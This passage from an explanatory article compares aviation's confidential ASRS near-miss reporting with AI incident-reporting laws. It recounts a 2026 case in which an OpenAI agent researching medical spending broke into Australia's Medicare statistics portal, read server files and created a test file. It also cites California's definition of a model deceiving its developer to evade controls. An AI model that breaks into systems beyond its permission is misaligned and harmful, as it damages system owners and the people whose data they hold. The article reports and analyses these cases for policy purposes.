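The ten-day limit is clever because pilots often have to decide whether to file before they know if anyone noticed their mistake. The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality since NASA took charge of it.

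NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023, or about 408 every working day. Between 2014 and 2023 it received about 928,000 reports and sent about 1,560 alerts, or about one for every 600. NASA has no power to fix problems itself, but the organisations it alerts often can. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots might not make out in bad weather. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait, and arranged to correct them.

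### Why accidents follow a different route

US rules require operators to report accidents and certain lesser incidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates crashes, according to CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*. If somebody sends an accident report to ASRS by mistake, NASA forwards it to the NTSB and the FAA with the reporter's name on it, and the confidentiality and waiver of penalties don't apply.

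The NTSB can examine the wreckage, play back the flight recorders and question everyone involved. It produces detailed accounts of a small number of events. ASRS has brief accounts of a very large number of events, mostly from one person's point of view, and its analysts don't inspect the aircraft.

It makes sense to require reports of crashes but leave reports of near misses voluntary. A crashed airliner is hard to hide, so the authorities can punish an airline that doesn't report it. A near miss may be known only to the two people in the cockpit, and a law that orders them to report it is almost impossible to enforce, so reporting depends on their willingness.

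### Whether it made flying safer

The best evidence that ASRS improves safety is the list of hazards that people corrected after an alert. A clearer X on closed pavement has plausibly kept some aircraft off it, although nobody can say whether it prevented a collision. NASA also chose these cases as examples of success, so a fuller assessment would need to include the alerts that led to no change.

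It is much harder to show how far ASRS reduced the accident rate. Flying became far safer during its lifetime, but engines, air traffic control and pilot training all improved too. NASA offered the system to the whole country at once, so no comparable group of US airlines did without it.

The number of reports doesn't measure how dangerous flying is. NASA received about 400 reports a month in the system's early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, 22 times as many. But there is more air traffic now, people can file online, and companies can send NASA copies of reports from their internal systems. The total fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic had grounded much of the world's air traffic.

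The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* says that people often treat the database as statistically valid when it "demonstrably" isn't. It adds that many airlines now record flight data automatically and encourage crews to explain unusual readings to the company, which may change what those crews report to NASA. The number of ASRS reports from an airline's crews could therefore change from one year to the next even if the number of near misses stayed the same.

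### What AI companies have to report

The AI Incident Database, a public collection that anyone can add to, covers alleged harms and near misses involving AI. Its editors work mostly from news stories and group stories about the same event into one incident. In 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, proposed a voluntary common reporting framework so that different databases and governments could compare their records. The framework has 29 fields, seven of them mandatory for those who use it.

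Several laws now go further and require companies to report. This is how the main European and American rules stand in December 2026:

| Rule | Who must report, and to whom | What they must report | Deadline | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Suppliers of AI for sensitive uses such as hiring or medical devices, to national authorities | Serious incidents | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or major disruption of critical infrastructure | December 2027 for most uses, August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
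| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of the most capable models, to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Developers that have signed it, to the AI Office | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | August 2025 |
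| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models (those trained with the most computing power), to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models, to the state | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours after determining that one has happened | January 2027 |

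This year the EU postponed the start date of the act's duties for high-risk systems. The code of practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the act's duty on general-purpose models.

The definitions matter more than the deadlines. Under the EU act, an incident is serious if it leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

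California's definition is narrower. It covers deaths and injuries that result from a stolen or altered model or from loss of control over one. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An incident without harm counts only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke such deception. New York's act, as amended this year, largely follows California's.

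Under these definitions, an AI agent could wrongly refund millions of dollars, or break into a company's servers and read its files, and no one would have to report it to California.

### The agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened files it had no permission to see on a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses Australian government documents that later became public to reconstruct who knew what and when.

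| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An agent researching medical spending fails to get non-public data from a government health institute, then breaks into Medicare's statistics portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a review of past agent runs |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
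| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's staff find the email |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the portal is vulnerable |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learn of the incident |
| 24 September | The government announces it |

OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. According to the company's email, the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public page without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the incident "minor" in terms of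 personal privacy, but also said it was serious.

The delay angered the government more than the harm did. Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government formally heard of the breach, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

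None of the rules in the table clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia anything. The EU's reporting duties for high-risk systems haven't started, and they probably wouldn't cover an internal research agent. The reporting duty for general-purpose models was in force, but reading files about health spending doesn't obviously count as serious harm.

The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, comes closest. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and mentions cyberattacks as an example. Whether it covers a break-in in Australia by an agent that OpenAI was using only internally is debatable. If it does, OpenAI should have reported the break-in by about 17 August, but the report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels.

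The incident almost certainly doesn't meet California's legal definition of a critical safety incident, because nobody was hurt and the agent got around Medicare's controls, not OpenAI's. If it did, OpenAI would have had until 27 August to report it. New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force. Its 72-hour deadline would have ended on 15 August, but its definition would have raised the same problem.

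Australia had no reporting duty of its own for such a case. Head Topics says the agent broke no current Australian law, but the federal police hadn't investigated, and they told a parliamentary inquiry that nobody had formally reported a crime. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament in October that reporting such incidents was voluntary, and both said they would welcome a requirement to do it, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*.

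### What a deadline would have changed

OpenAI's email arrived 83 days after the break-in. OpenAI recorded the incident up to 54 days after the break-in and sent the email at least 29 days after that. The American deadlines and those in the EU's code all start when the developer discovers or becomes aware of the incident, so even a three-day limit would have shortened the wait only to about 57 days.

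The rest of the delay occurred because nobody detected the break-in promptly. OpenAI found it by reviewing what Information Age describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Services Australia hadn't noticed it. If somebody had caught it within days, OpenAI would have had a clear warning about three weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

If a company has to report failures only after it discovers them, it can benefit from not looking for them. A developer that never reviewed its old runs would have had nothing to report and would have missed no deadline. Martelaro and colleagues heard of companies that avoided hazard analysis for a similar reason. Rules that require companies to report failures therefore need to require them to monitor for failures too.

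OpenAI also sent the email to the wrong place, an inbox for security tips from the public that staff checked once a day, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. NASA's two analysts have five working days to read a pilot's report, but everyone in aviation knows where to send one. A government that wants companies to report within hours has to give them an address that staff monitor around the clock.

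On 10 November the Australian government said it would require AI companies to report immediately when their models "go rogue", according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. This isn't law yet, and the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. The review behind the announcement recommends only that officials consider such a requirement and gives no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government has promised national standards by the end of this year, which are supposed to set out how companies must notify it.

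### How reports can rise while failures become rarer

The number of reports is a product of three things:

reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures reported

A reader who sees only the total can't tell which of the three has changed. Suppose a company's AI agent becomes more reliable and more popular in the same year, and the press starts to take an interest in its mistakes:

| | Last year | This year |
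|---|---|---|
| Uses | 100 million | 500 million |
| Failure rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 250,000 |
| Failures | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share reported | 5% | 10% |
| Reports | 50 | 200 |

Failure reports have quadrupled even though each use of the agent is 60% less likely to fail, so a newspaper would be wrong to call the agent four times as dangerous.

Reports can also fall while failures rise. Suppose a customer sues over one of the reports, the company's lawyers tell staff to put less in writing, and the share of failures reported drops to 1%. There would then be only 20 reports this year, and the agent would seem to have improved by 60% since last year even though its failures had doubled.

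AI incident databases rarely record how many times a system was used, because few companies publish that number. Waymo's crash figures are informative largely because the company also publishes its mileage. For a general-purpose agent, even the right unit of use is unclear, since one use may be a question about the weather and another a week of programming.

News coverage adds another bias. A journalist will write about an AI agent that breaks into a government website, but not about one that sends a parcel to the wrong street. A database built from news stories will therefore overrepresent strange failures at famous companies, even if dull failures do more harm in total. It also can't include a failure until journalists report it. The Medicare break-in couldn't enter a public database in July because nobody outside OpenAI knew about it.

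Definitions of an incident also differ. The AI Incident Database lists the Medicare break-in, in which an AI agent did something its developer didn't intend, as incident 1707. Incident 1275 is a November 2025 phishing campaign in which criminals impersonated Australian government services, purportedly using AI. The database counts each as one incident, although the phishing campaign seems to be an ordinary fraud committed with AI. California would probably count neither. The numbering has advanced by more than 400 between the two entries, but we can't tell much from that about whether AI systems fail more often than they used to.

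Someone who merges two lists of incidents by date could easily count the same one twice. The AI Incident Database dates the Medicare break-in to 18 June, while Information Age dates it to 19 June. Both are right, because it happened early in the morning in Australia, when it was still the previous day in California.

A single reliable report still proves that a failure is possible, and a detailed one lets other developers test their own systems for it. If ten hospitals report the same wrong dose, the supplier can start looking for the fault without knowing the failure rate, but it needs the rate to decide whether a new version is safer than the old one.

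### Voluntary or mandatory

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) had received two million reports by the end of 2023, partly because pilots who report can avoid FAA penalties. An AI company that has broken no law faces no such penalty, so it would have much less reason to report under a system that copied aviation's voluntary reporting without the rules behind it.

Companies also have different incentives from pilots. Suppose an AI developer discovers an incident that nobody else has noticed. Reporting it would cost $10 million in fines and lawsuits. Hiding it would cost $50 million if it came out, but there is only a 10% chance of that, so the expected cost of hiding it is $5 million. A company that cared only about money would therefore hide the incident.

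A regulator could make reporting cheaper than concealment in three ways. It could promise leniency that cut the cost of reporting to $2 million. It could raise the cost of concealment, if discovered, to $200 million, which at a 10% chance of exposure is an expected cost of $20 million. Legal protection for employees who speak up, which California's law includes, would also work if it raised the chance of exposure to 30%.

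Increasing only the fine for the incident itself would backfire. An extra $20 million would raise the cost of reporting to $30 million but the expected cost of hiding to only $7 million, because a company that hid the incident would pay the larger fine only if someone caught it.

Australia's review recommends exploring protection for companies that promptly disclose incidents and near misses, similar to existing limits on how Australian agencies can use information that companies share about cyberattacks. But it also recommends that officials consider a criminal offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. Bot Mutiny reports that Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, supports criminal liability for the people in charge because the companies are so wealthy that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough".

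Walsh may be right about fines, but an executive who could go to prison has a strong reason not to send the email. Aviation deals with this problem by protecting the report but not the conduct it describes. The FAA can't use what a pilot tells NASA, but it can act on evidence from elsewhere, and it doesn't waive penalties for deliberate violations. Australia could do the same for near misses and still prosecute a company that hid a serious incident. This would resemble the American aviation system, in which operators must report accidents and crews may report everything else in confidence.

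### Public or confidential

Publishing reports lets other people act on them. An agency with a similar statistics portal would want to know how the agent got into Medicare's, and another AI developer would want to check whether its own agents had done anything similar. Customers can also use published reports to decide which products to avoid. But confidential reports are likely to be franker, and they don't tell criminals about a weakness before anyone has repaired it.

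ASRS gets some of both benefits by publishing reports without names. That would be harder with AI, because only a handful of companies develop the most capable models. A report of a missed turn near Chicago could be about any of the hundreds of thousands of pilots in the United States, but if a report described one of these companies' agents entering a government health portal, journalists would have only a few companies to consider. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. With so few companies covered, those summaries may have to be vague to keep the companies anonymous.

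The people affected need to know much sooner than that, and to know who was responsible. A sensible rule would require a developer to tell them and the regulator immediately, and to publish a technical account after the repair. Ideally, a body other than the regulator would also receive reports of near misses, for the same reason the FAA handed its reports to NASA.

Governments can be as reluctant to publish as companies. Albanese said the investigation would examine why Services Australia's systems failed to detect the agent. His government has released the review's 18 recommendations but not its findings, so people who run similar websites elsewhere still can't use it to learn what to look for.
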